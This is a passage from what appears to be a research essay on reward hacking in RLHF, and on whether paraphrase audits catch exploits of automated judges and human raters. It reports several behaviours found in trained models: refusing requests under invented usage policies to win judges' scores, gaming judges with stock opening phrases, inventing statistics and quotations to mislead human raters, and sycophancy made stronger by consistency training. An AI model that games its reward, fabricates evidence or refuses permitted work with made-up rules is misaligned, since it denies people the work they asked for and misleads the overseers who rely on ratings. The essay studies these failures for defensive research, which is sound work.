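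Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a much simpler exploit by accident, which they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model on questions with known answers, using an automated judge that compared each response with the correct answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The training collapsed when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings, such as a phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge kept marking these as correct.

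The researchers then gave judges ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, in place of real answers. On a set of factual and common-sense questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, did not reliably help.

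Four of the ten responses were the same one-word heading in different languages, so the results also show how well this exploit works after an auditor translates it. The table shows how often each judge accepted the word as a correct answer.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.2% | 68.0% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.6% | 69.7% | 54.6% | 31.0% |
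| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o, the exploit depends heavily on the language. Comparing the English and Japanese verdicts would expose it on nearly every question where the English word works. With Llama-3-70B, the same comparison would find a disagreement on at least 38.6% of questions, but the judge might accept both words on as many as 31.0%. Comparing English with Chinese might find almost no disagreements, because the acceptance rates are nearly equal. Whether this exploit counts as invariant therefore depends on the judge and the transformation family. An auditor has even fewer ways to test a response that consists of a single punctuation mark, because it has no wording to change.

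Zhao and colleagues fixed this weakness by retraining the judges. They took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labeled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, none of which were in the training data. The smaller of the two judges also agreed closely with people on 500 ordinary responses. As with adversarial training of image classifiers, the improvement came from examples whose correct verdict was known, rather than from a consistency check.

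*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found more such phrases through a wider search. It looked among the words each judge was likely to produce next, because a language model in training might plausibly write these too. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, the judge accepted the phrases in place of an answer more than 90% of the time. The ten responses from Zhao and colleagues were accepted 54% to 72% of the time.

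### Training a model against a judge

Alazraki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write instructions that would raise a judge's scores. A second model followed these instructions to answer each question, and the judge scored the answer from 1 to 10. Training changed only the model that wrote the instructions. The table shows average scores for the smallest answering model on a standard set of open-ended questions.

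| Rater | Without trained instructions | With trained instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge used in training | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |
| People | 6.22 | 6.24 |

All four judges gave higher scores, even the three that had played no part in the training. The human raters, who did not know which responses came from the trained system, saw almost no difference. Accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions did not improve either. Across all the answering models, it was 45.9% without the trained instructions and 44.2% with them.

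The training didn't reward the model for hiding the manipulation, but it was still hard to detect. Annotators who knew about the possible attacks marked 14% of these responses as manipulated, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the new answers scored higher on mathematics and reasoning because of their layout, which had separate paragraphs with clear headings. If they are right, an audit that rewords each sentence but keeps the headings would miss the exploit. Removing the headings would reveal it, but only if the auditor has decided that headings don't make an answer better.

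The experiment also shows that an exploit that works on automated judges may not work on people. This one worked on every judge, including three from other companies, but failed on human raters.

Longer training can raise a judge's scores while lowering the true quality of responses, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training on clinical counselling and creative writing steadily raised reward-model scores, but performance on separate tests improved at first and then declined. Penalties that changed during training kept test performance improving for much longer.

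Over-optimisation can also occur without training, because a large enough search will find responses that a judge rates incorrectly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges of harmful content with more than 6,000 human labels. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a forbidden request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Much of its apparent success came from harmless responses that the judge had wrongly rated as harmful. If a judge makes this error on one harmless response in 1,000, it will make about ten such errors in 10,000 harmless responses.

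Researchers studying over-optimisation often use a stronger automated judge's scores as a proxy for true quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained language models to score well with the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, their scores rose during training while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, which is the usual pattern in over-optimisation. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b.

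The responses showed that the models had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare that the refusal was appropriate. They learned to do this even though the judges' instructions included a rule against responses written to get high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

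This is the clearest candidate for an invariant exploit among the experiments on automated judges, because a faithful paraphrase would still contain the refusal, the invented policy and the praise for refusing. But Liu and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so the judges may have been responding to particular wording. A person who had asked for a story would also notice immediately that the response didn't contain one.

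### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also look for disagreement between reward models rather than between wordings. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar responses. To make use of this, a developer can train an ensemble of several reward models and reward each response with their average or lowest score. If an exploit fools only one of five models, the lowest score still comes from a model that wasn't fooled.

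When a developer compares the scores from an ensemble, an error that all the scores share cancels out, as it does in an audit. Training against the ensemble therefore still rewards exploits that every member scores too highly.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles in the 2023 paper *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text) than when only the final stage differed. Some exploits still worked because every member made similar mistakes.

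Alazraki and colleagues found that all four of their judges overrated the same responses, which suggests that judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. Still, the success of more varied ensembles is encouraging for auditors. If the parallel holds, an audit should catch more when its versions of a response differ in more than a few words.

### Stability and resistance to exploits

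An auditor could use a judge's consistency as a sign that it is hard to exploit if the two properties occurred together. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *PReMISE*, a study of rubrics, the written criteria an automated judge uses to score responses. To measure consistency, they paraphrased each rubric and calculated the rank correlation between the judge's scores under the original and the paraphrase. A correlation of 1 means that the order of the responses did not change.

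To test resistance to exploits, they had one language model write responses intended to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored these responses. A third, which saw neither the score nor the first model's strategy, decided whether each high-scoring response was an exploit. The table shows results for four of the nine sets of rubrics they tested, averaged over four collections of human preferences.

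| Rubrics | Stability under paraphrase | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.702 | 33.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.585 | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, edited only to resist exploits | 0.585 | 29.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.365 | 29.7% |

In these results, stability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. AutoRule and the edited PReMISE rubrics were equally stable, but attackers succeeded much more often against AutoRule. Auto-Rubric was by far the least stable of the nine sets, yet it was the hardest to exploit.

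Editing rubrics against known exploits also had little effect on their stability under paraphrase. One set of edits reduced the share of exploit attempts that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%, while stability rose from 0.597 to 0.609. The edits, which included score caps and instructions not to reward particular features, changed what the judge rewarded, and comparing wordings doesn't measure that.

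The comparison has two weaknesses. Roy and colleagues paraphrased the judge's instructions rather than the responses, so they did not test an audit in which raters see reworded responses. They also relied on a language model to confirm the exploits. When three people checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with 72.7% of the exploits the model had identified in that sample.

### The missing experiment

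No published study appears to have run the central experiment, which would put paraphrase or order-swap checks into a language model's reward and then measure the true quality of its responses. Wu and colleagues made a reward model consistent but did not penalise individual responses for failing an audit. Alazraki and Liu trained models against judges, but without an audit. Cundy and Gleave put a check into the training signal, but it was a lie detector.

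Researchers could combine these designs by training two copies of a language model against the same judge. One copy would receive the judge's score, and the other would receive the average score over several wordings minus a penalty for variation between them. At intervals, they would measure the quality of both models' responses and audit them with kinds of rewording not used in training.

If training against the audit selects for invariant exploits, the second model's flag rate should fall while its scores rise faster than the quality of its responses. The audit would still be useful if the second model's responses were better than the first model's at the same distance from the starting model. Both could be true, as in the invented example where the audit reduced exploits overall but made invariant ones more common.

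The computation required is one obstacle. Liu and colleagues used as much hardware to run their reasoning judges as to train the language model, and some runs took around 120 hours. Scoring every response in four wordings would require four times as much judging, plus writing the paraphrases.

Measuring true quality is harder. Wu and colleagues relied on an automated judge, and the model that Liu and colleagues chose as their standard gave high scores to invented excuses. Questions with checkable answers would avoid that problem, but they cover only some of what raters assess. For the rest, people would have to grade the responses with enough time and information to notice what they would miss in a quick rating.

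## Evidence from human raters

Because nobody can compute a gradient through a person, an attacker who wants to mislead people has to optimise against a stand-in, such as a network that imitates their answers, and hope that the result also works on them. Experimenters have done this with pictures, simple decisions and written answers, and their results show that optimisation can find weaknesses in human judgment. It is much less clear whether those weaknesses survive rewording, because most of the experiments didn't test it.

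### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed each alteration on ten image classifiers at once to make it more likely to work on people too. They gave each classifier an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The alterations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough for people to notice but not enough to hide the subject. Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

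An alteration could cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see, so the experimenters also showed pictures with the pattern turned upside down. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the animal, and it changed the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Their participant numbers match those of the 2018 experiment in every condition, so their result is probably a new analysis of the same data, not a replication.

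In another condition, neither label was right. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attackers' label more than half the time, so the pattern must have done more than blur the picture. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

People with unlimited time generally recognised the original subject, so a check that gave them a second, longer look would catch most of these mistakes. Veerabadran and colleagues did find a small effect without a time limit. People made errors on 13.5% of the altered cat and dog images, compared with 8.9% when the pattern was flipped. The researchers acknowledge that the upright pattern may have covered details that people needed.

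Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that in earlier attacks on classifiers, alterations that had to work on more models or from more viewpoints sometimes looked more meaningful to people. The cat that EOT altered to be classified as a computer has computer-like features, and the patch that classifiers label a toaster looks a little like one. An alteration may survive many transformations partly because it contains real features of the thing it imitates. If the same is true of exploits of raters, some of those that survive every rewording may do so because they make the response slightly better.

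### Longer viewing and larger effects

To measure weaker influences, Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed something else. In one experiment, the researchers altered one copy towards "cat" and added a mirror image of the same pattern to the other. The limit on the change to each colour value ranged from 2 to 16 steps.

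Each of the three experiments of this kind had almost 400 participants. They chose the copy that the networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the alteration. It would be very hard to detect in any single item, because when 25 people choose between two equally good options, the share who choose either one has a standard error of 10 points. The bias is also not clearly an error, since neither answer is wrong when neither copy shows a cat.

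Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by using adversarially trained classifiers as the stand-in when computing alterations. The alterations had a length of 30, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. The difference between two unrelated photographs typically has a length of about 130. The study showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among nine kinds of animal.

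About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attackers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so a longer look, which weakened the 2018 effect, might not protect people here, although 800 milliseconds is still brief.

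Whether these people made mistakes is debatable. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as changed if it differs from the category of the original photograph. But if a photograph of a dog is altered until most people see a crab, it may have become a picture of a crab. Tramèr and colleagues faced the same situation when they turned one handwritten digit into another, and they treated people's labels as correct. Elsayed and colleagues had already noted that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

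Adversarially trained classifiers, whose errors are closer to people's, were good guides to human weaknesses, while ordinary classifiers were poor ones. The choice of stand-in also matters for ratings, because RLHF uses a reward model in place of human raters. Making the reward model imitate raters more accurately removes exploits that work only on the model, but it may also lead training more directly to exploits that work on people.

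Researchers have disagreed about how far people and classifiers share their errors. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could reliably guess the labels machines would give to many kinds of adversarial image. A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The dispute mostly concerns images that look strange to people, and guessing a machine's label is different from making its mistake. Still, the dispute shows that an experiment's design can create apparent agreement, which is why the flipped patterns and mirror images are important.

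### Steering people's decisions

The same approach works on choices that don't depend on vision. In experiments published in 2020, researchers trained a recurrent neural network to imitate how people decide in simple tasks. They then trained a computer opponent to push the network towards decisions they had chosen, and tested it on real people. It succeeded in all three tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and playing a game with a partner.

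Later experiments applied the idea to advice from AI systems. The researchers modelled how people combine a recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to steer people's decisions. These altered explanations influenced people in a range of tasks, often without their noticing anything wrong.

RLHF has the same two stages, with the reward model imitating human raters. However, the researchers in the choice experiments set out to manipulate people, whereas any manipulation in RLHF would be a side effect. Manipulation is also less certain to succeed through written responses. When Alazraki and colleagues optimised instructions against an automated judge, four judges gave higher scores but human ratings hardly changed.

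### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on raters, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could check whether the answers people approved were right. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program.

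They trained models with three kinds of reward. One reward model for the reading task was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. Another was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

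Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The responses covered 250 questions per task and came from models before and after training. The raters didn't know which model had written each response, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

Training increased people's approval rate by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 for programming. The share of correct responses barely rose. The table shows how often people's verdicts were wrong and how often they approved an incorrect response.

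| Training reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong responses approved, before | Wrong responses approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, which is too many for a few gullible people to account for it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead, its responses became more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

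The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model produced plausible statistics and quotations, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and no longer contradicted itself. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

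Most of these features would survive a faithful paraphrase. An invented statistic remains after the auditor rewords the text around it, and renaming a program's variables doesn't change which tests it passes. But restructuring the program could make its mistake easier to see, so an audit might catch some of the errors caused by unreadable code. These are predictions from the content of the responses, since Wen and colleagues' main experiments did not include reworded versions.

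The time limit probably contributed as well. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could not read everything that might contradict an argument. They would have lacked the same information however the argument was worded.

### An objection to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was unrealistic. The program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never received the story. Because the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.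 When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Shortening the stories explains much of the lack of improvement, but perhaps not all of the original result.

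The lead researcher of the original paper told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the story because the human judges in earlier research could not read the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other information to help them. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but they did not rerun the training for that task or repeat any of the human evaluations.

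Their objection is strong against the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but weaker against the finding that people can be misled in this way. The human evaluators had the story in front of them and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The pattern common to both studies also fits the earlier formula for training against a reward, in which exploits spread furthest when the model can't write a good honest answer. Here the model became more convincing when shortened stories made good answers nearly impossible, whereas with the full stories, correct answers earned more reward.

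### Persuasion, confidence and length

Raters may approve an answer because it is long and confident. Wen and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on such mistakes, one by Tom Hosking and colleagues on assertive responses and one by Samia Kabir and colleagues on verbose ones. Recent persuasion experiments offer more detail about both features, although they measure changes of opinion instead of ratings.

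Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation on an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, 8.2 points less than the AI systems did.

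The advantage extended to donations in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the experimenters limited an AI system to human length and writing speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limits on length and speed were applied together, so the result can't show which mattered more. They also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of words did.

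The link between claims and persuasion may not be entirely causal. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims per conversation, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Confident language explained none of the AI systems' lead. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words and fewer cautious words than people did, and adjusting for both did not reduce their lead. This doesn't rule out an effect of tone on raters, because the comparison was between persuaders, not between versions of the same message in different tones.

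Persuading someone does not necessarily lead them into error. Agreement with a policy has no correct score, giving to charity is not a mistake, and someone who changes their mind after learning 37 true facts has good reason to. The finding most relevant to raters is that people could not tell when the facts were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a sense of having learned something as accurate claims were.

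A faithful paraphrase of an AI system's message would contain all the same claims, true and false. An auditor could detect the effect of the number of claims only by deleting some, but a shorter answer with fewer facts may deserve a lower rating. Neither the experiment by Wen and colleagues nor the main results of Hackenburg and colleagues include a comparison of the same content in different words.

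Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When the experimenters contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect training, because developers record a rater's verdict straight after the response.

Some ways of optimising text don't mislead readers. Attacks on text classifiers often swap words for near-synonyms or introduce misspellings, and people tend to notice. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, describe an earlier test in which judges correctly identified 69.2% of film reviews altered by one such attack, compared with 50% by guessing. These edits depend on particular words, so an audit that rewords a response would probably remove them anyway.

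### Which errors an audit would catch

An invariance audit catches an error if its cause changes from one version to the next. The table sorts the causes by this test.

| Cause of the error | Does it change between versions? | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a response, or "saved" instead of "die" | Yes | Experiments that varied the order or wording |
| Emotional wording or an appeal to authority | Usually | An experiment that varied the wording of claims |
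| Code that is hard to read | Only if the auditor restructures it | Evaluators' behaviour, with no reworded versions |
| A confident tone | Only if the auditor changes the tone | Studies of assertive responses |
| A large number of claims | Only if the auditor removes some | A correlation with persuasion |
| Invented or one-sided evidence | No | Evaluators' comments, with no reworded versions |
| Too little time or knowledge to check | No | Error rates under a time limit, with no reworded versions |

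Order and framing effects are the easiest to deal with. Swapping two responses exposes a preference for whichever comes first, and averaging the two verdicts removes it. Averaging is less reliable for framing, because the midpoint between what philosophers chose under the "saved" and "die" wordings is not necessarily the right choice. Even so, the audit shows that the wording matters.

Errors from missing knowledge have the opposite pattern, staying the same across versions. A rater who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous will approve every faithful version of an answer that recommends it. If the answer omits the one study that contradicts it, each new version will omit it too, because adding the study would change the content. Unchecked citations also go unnoticed, because the rater sees a plausible title in each version and has no time to look it up. In the earlier notation, these errors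 belong to the average error ē, which cancels when the auditor compares versions.

Many real exploits will combine the two kinds. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model presented invented statistics as quotations about studies by named researchers. Paraphrasing the quotations as ordinary sentences would keep the false figures but might make them less impressive. Some evaluators would then stop approving the answer, and others would not. The auditor's measured gap in approval would reflect only the part of the error that came from the quotation marks.

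The human evidence has a serious gap because none of these experiments directly shows an error that stays the same across versions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied wording and order, De Lima and colleagues varied wording, and Watts and colleagues varied order. These experiments could detect only errors that change between versions, or measure how rare such changes were. The experiments on altered pictures varied viewing time and the starting picture, but an audit of written responses could not use those transformations. Wen and colleagues, who had the correct answers and the strongest effects on raters, did not vary the wording. The nearest thing to direct evidence of an invariant error is still the surplus of believed claims in the study by De Lima and colleagues.

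A fairly small experiment could fill the gap. Researchers could take the wrong answers from the model trained on the task-specific reward, have someone paraphrase them without changing any factual claim, and show the two wordings to separate groups of raters. If approval stayed near 65%, the exploit would be invariant under paraphrase. If it fell towards 41%, the rate before training, the exploit would depend mainly on wording. Detecting a fall of 12 points, about half of that difference, would take roughly 260 judgments of each wording at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Somewhat more would be needed if each person judged several answers.

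## Where raters differ from classifiers, and how an audit can stay informative

The people who broke the image defences had copies of the classifiers and could query them as often as they liked, but nobody has a copy of a human rater. Raters also differ from classifiers in other ways, some of which help the auditor while others make exploits easier.

### Few verdicts and no gradients

Athalye's robust picture of a cat took 3,000 gradient computations. Human raters supply no gradients, and each verdict takes time and money. Suppose a training run has 100,000 prompts with four responses each. Auditing every response in two wordings, with 25 people judging each wording, would take 20 million verdicts.

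Developers get around the shortage of human verdicts by using a reward model, which, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, removes the need to ask people about every response. A reward model can score millions of responses, and it has gradients. To audit every response, a developer would need a similar substitute, such as a model that predicts which responses human raters would judge inconsistently. Training would then rely mostly on models of the raters and the audit, so it could search for exploits at length despite the shortage of human verdicts.

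The search would be less accurate, though, because some exploits of a reward model fail on people, as the trained instructions did in Alazraki and colleagues' experiment.

### Raters who think, confer and learn

People can reason about a response, ask a colleague or look something up. Thinking harder alone does not seem to be enough to remove the effects of wording and order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to reflect, and those effects did not detectably shrink. Conferring helps when one rater knows something the others don't, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

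A rater can also get help from a model that points out flaws. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that such help does not protect against a response that fools both the rater and the model.

A more important difference is that raters can learn. The classifiers in the attacks stayed fixed while the attackers worked, but raters who notice an exploit can start to mark it down. Some readers of FAR.AI's essay objected that this makes a reward model's weaknesses much less serious. They argued that the reward model only has to be right about the responses the language model currently writes, and developers can collect fresh ratings of these as training continues. If an exploit fooled the reward model, it would turn up in the next batch, raters would give it a low score, and the retrained reward model would stop rewarding it.

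Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this process over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its preferences as the truth. In each round, they used it to compare pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons, and then trained a language model against the smaller reward model for 6,000 steps.

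Fresh labels helped a lot. After one round, training that moved the language model far from its starting point pushed its true score below zero, but in later rounds the score stayed positive at the same distance. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every setting. The best approach kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted the language model from its original version each round. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who discovers an exploit late may therefore have to discard the language model as well as correct the ratings.

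FAR.AI's essay had already warned that people may not correct exploits in time, so the dispute is about how many ratings it takes to remove one. People can keep up if a few low scores teach the reward model to recognise a whole class of tricks, but not if every variant needs its own examples. Wolf and colleagues closed much of the gap with about 4,000 comparisons, which is some evidence that people can keep up, but their language model had only 410 million parameters.

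Their experiment also can't show what happens when the raters are wrong, because the simulated raters were right by definition. Suppose a response deserves 5 and the reward model gives it 9. Fresh ratings correct the mistake if people give the response 5, but each new round confirms it if they also give it 9. Exploits that also fool the raters therefore survive relabelling until somebody notices them.

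### Open-ended rewording and unlimited responses

The image defences drew their transformations from a list that an attacker could read in the code. There is no complete list of ways to reword a paragraph, so no training run can cover them all. But an auditor has to get the rewordings from somewhere, usually a language model with a standard prompt, and that model's rewordings will follow patterns. If it always keeps the numbers, the headings and the order of the claims, an exploit that relies on an invented statistic or a neat layout will survive every version it writes. Like EOT, training needs only samples of the rewordings, not a description of these patterns.

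An auditor can widen the family by using several language models and some human writers, but a wider family makes it harder to be sure that every version deserves the same rating.

Exploits are also less constrained than adversarial images. An image attacker had to stay within a perturbation budget, and surviving a wider range of transformations usually took a larger change. Nobody compares a model's response with an honest original, so if one invented study doesn't convince raters, the model can add another. The KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but a fluent response with two invented studies may be almost as typical of the starting model as a response with one.

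Raters read the response, so they may notice a trick that has to be made larger to survive the audit. Annotators easily spotted a stock phrase, but they could barely tell answers produced with trained instructions from ordinary ones. Developers could also limit the length of responses, which would leave less room for unchecked claims but would also cut some useful detail. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limits on length and writing speed eliminated an AI system's lead over coached debaters.

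### Whether the honest answer is the most stable

The most hopeful argument for invariance audits is that honesty may be the easiest way to pass them. A true account remains true when reworded, while a false one may persuade only in a particular phrasing or only if the reader doesn't think of a particular question. If honest responses earn high ratings in every wording and most exploits don't, penalising variation in ratings across wordings will favour honesty.

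Experiments that reward models for agreeing with themselves give some evidence on this. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Training therefore reinforces the right answer if the model gives it 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, but reinforces the wrong answer if those percentages are swapped. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that checking for agreement outside training can make a model's answers more accurate, but that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

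Results from training depend on how good the model already is. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting improved only models that had already had extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose model improved on science questions for a while, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A small Llama model gained nothing from weak rewards unless the researchers first trained it on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among a model's answers rose much faster when training rewarded the majority answer than when it rewarded the correct one, but accuracy didn't rise to match.

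Africa and Mani (2026) studied behavioural faults as well as wrong answers in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately trained one of four faults into each model, then applied seven methods meant to make a model's outputs more consistent.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples | 72% |
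| Cheating on tests and graders | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic | 25% |

One method trained the model to have the same internal activations whether or not the prompt contained a biasing cue. On average, it reduced cheating by 55.2 percentage points but increased agreement with wrong arithmetic by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the cheating took many forms. The difference between a smaller and a larger model's responses was about ten times as large for cheating as for sycophancy.

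This pattern resembles the distinction between framing-dependent and invariant exploits, but its cause is less clear. Training a model on one of its own answers to each prompt, with no consistency check, also reduced cheating in 70% of runs and didn't increase sycophancy, so much of the benefit may have come from the retraining itself. Sycophancy grew mostly in models without prior instruction training. In one comparison, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in those models and hardly at all in the instruction-trained versions. The comparison with human raters is also limited because these methods made models consistent with themselves, whereas an invariance audit checks people's verdicts about a model.

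The experiments suggest that pressure for consistency strengthens whatever is already stable. An audit should help most on tasks where the model can find a good honest answer and raters can recognise it, and least where agreeing with the user is the easiest way to please everyone.

### Consistent raters leave less to find

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, a random defence adds less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant. Auditors have a related problem, because an audit can find less as raters become more consistent.

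Suppose an exploit adds 30 points to a response's rating in one wording and 10 in another. An auditor who flags gaps of 15 points or more will catch it. The developer then trains the raters to be consistent, and the exploit adds 20 points in both wordings. The average error hasn't changed, but the auditor now finds no gap. The auditor would also find no gap if the training had taught the raters to ignore the exploit, so a falling flag rate doesn't show which of the two happened.

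Reducing random noise, by contrast, helps the auditor. If the standard deviation of single ratings fell from 20 points to 10, the standard error of the gap between two groups of 25 raters would fall from about 5.7 to 2.8. The auditor could then flag gaps half as large, down to 7.5 points, with the same risk of a false alarm. Training raters to apply a scale steadily is therefore useful, but rewarding them for giving the same verdict on every wording is risky.

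### What different checks can detect

A developer who wants to know whether raters are right, and not merely consistent, needs other checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
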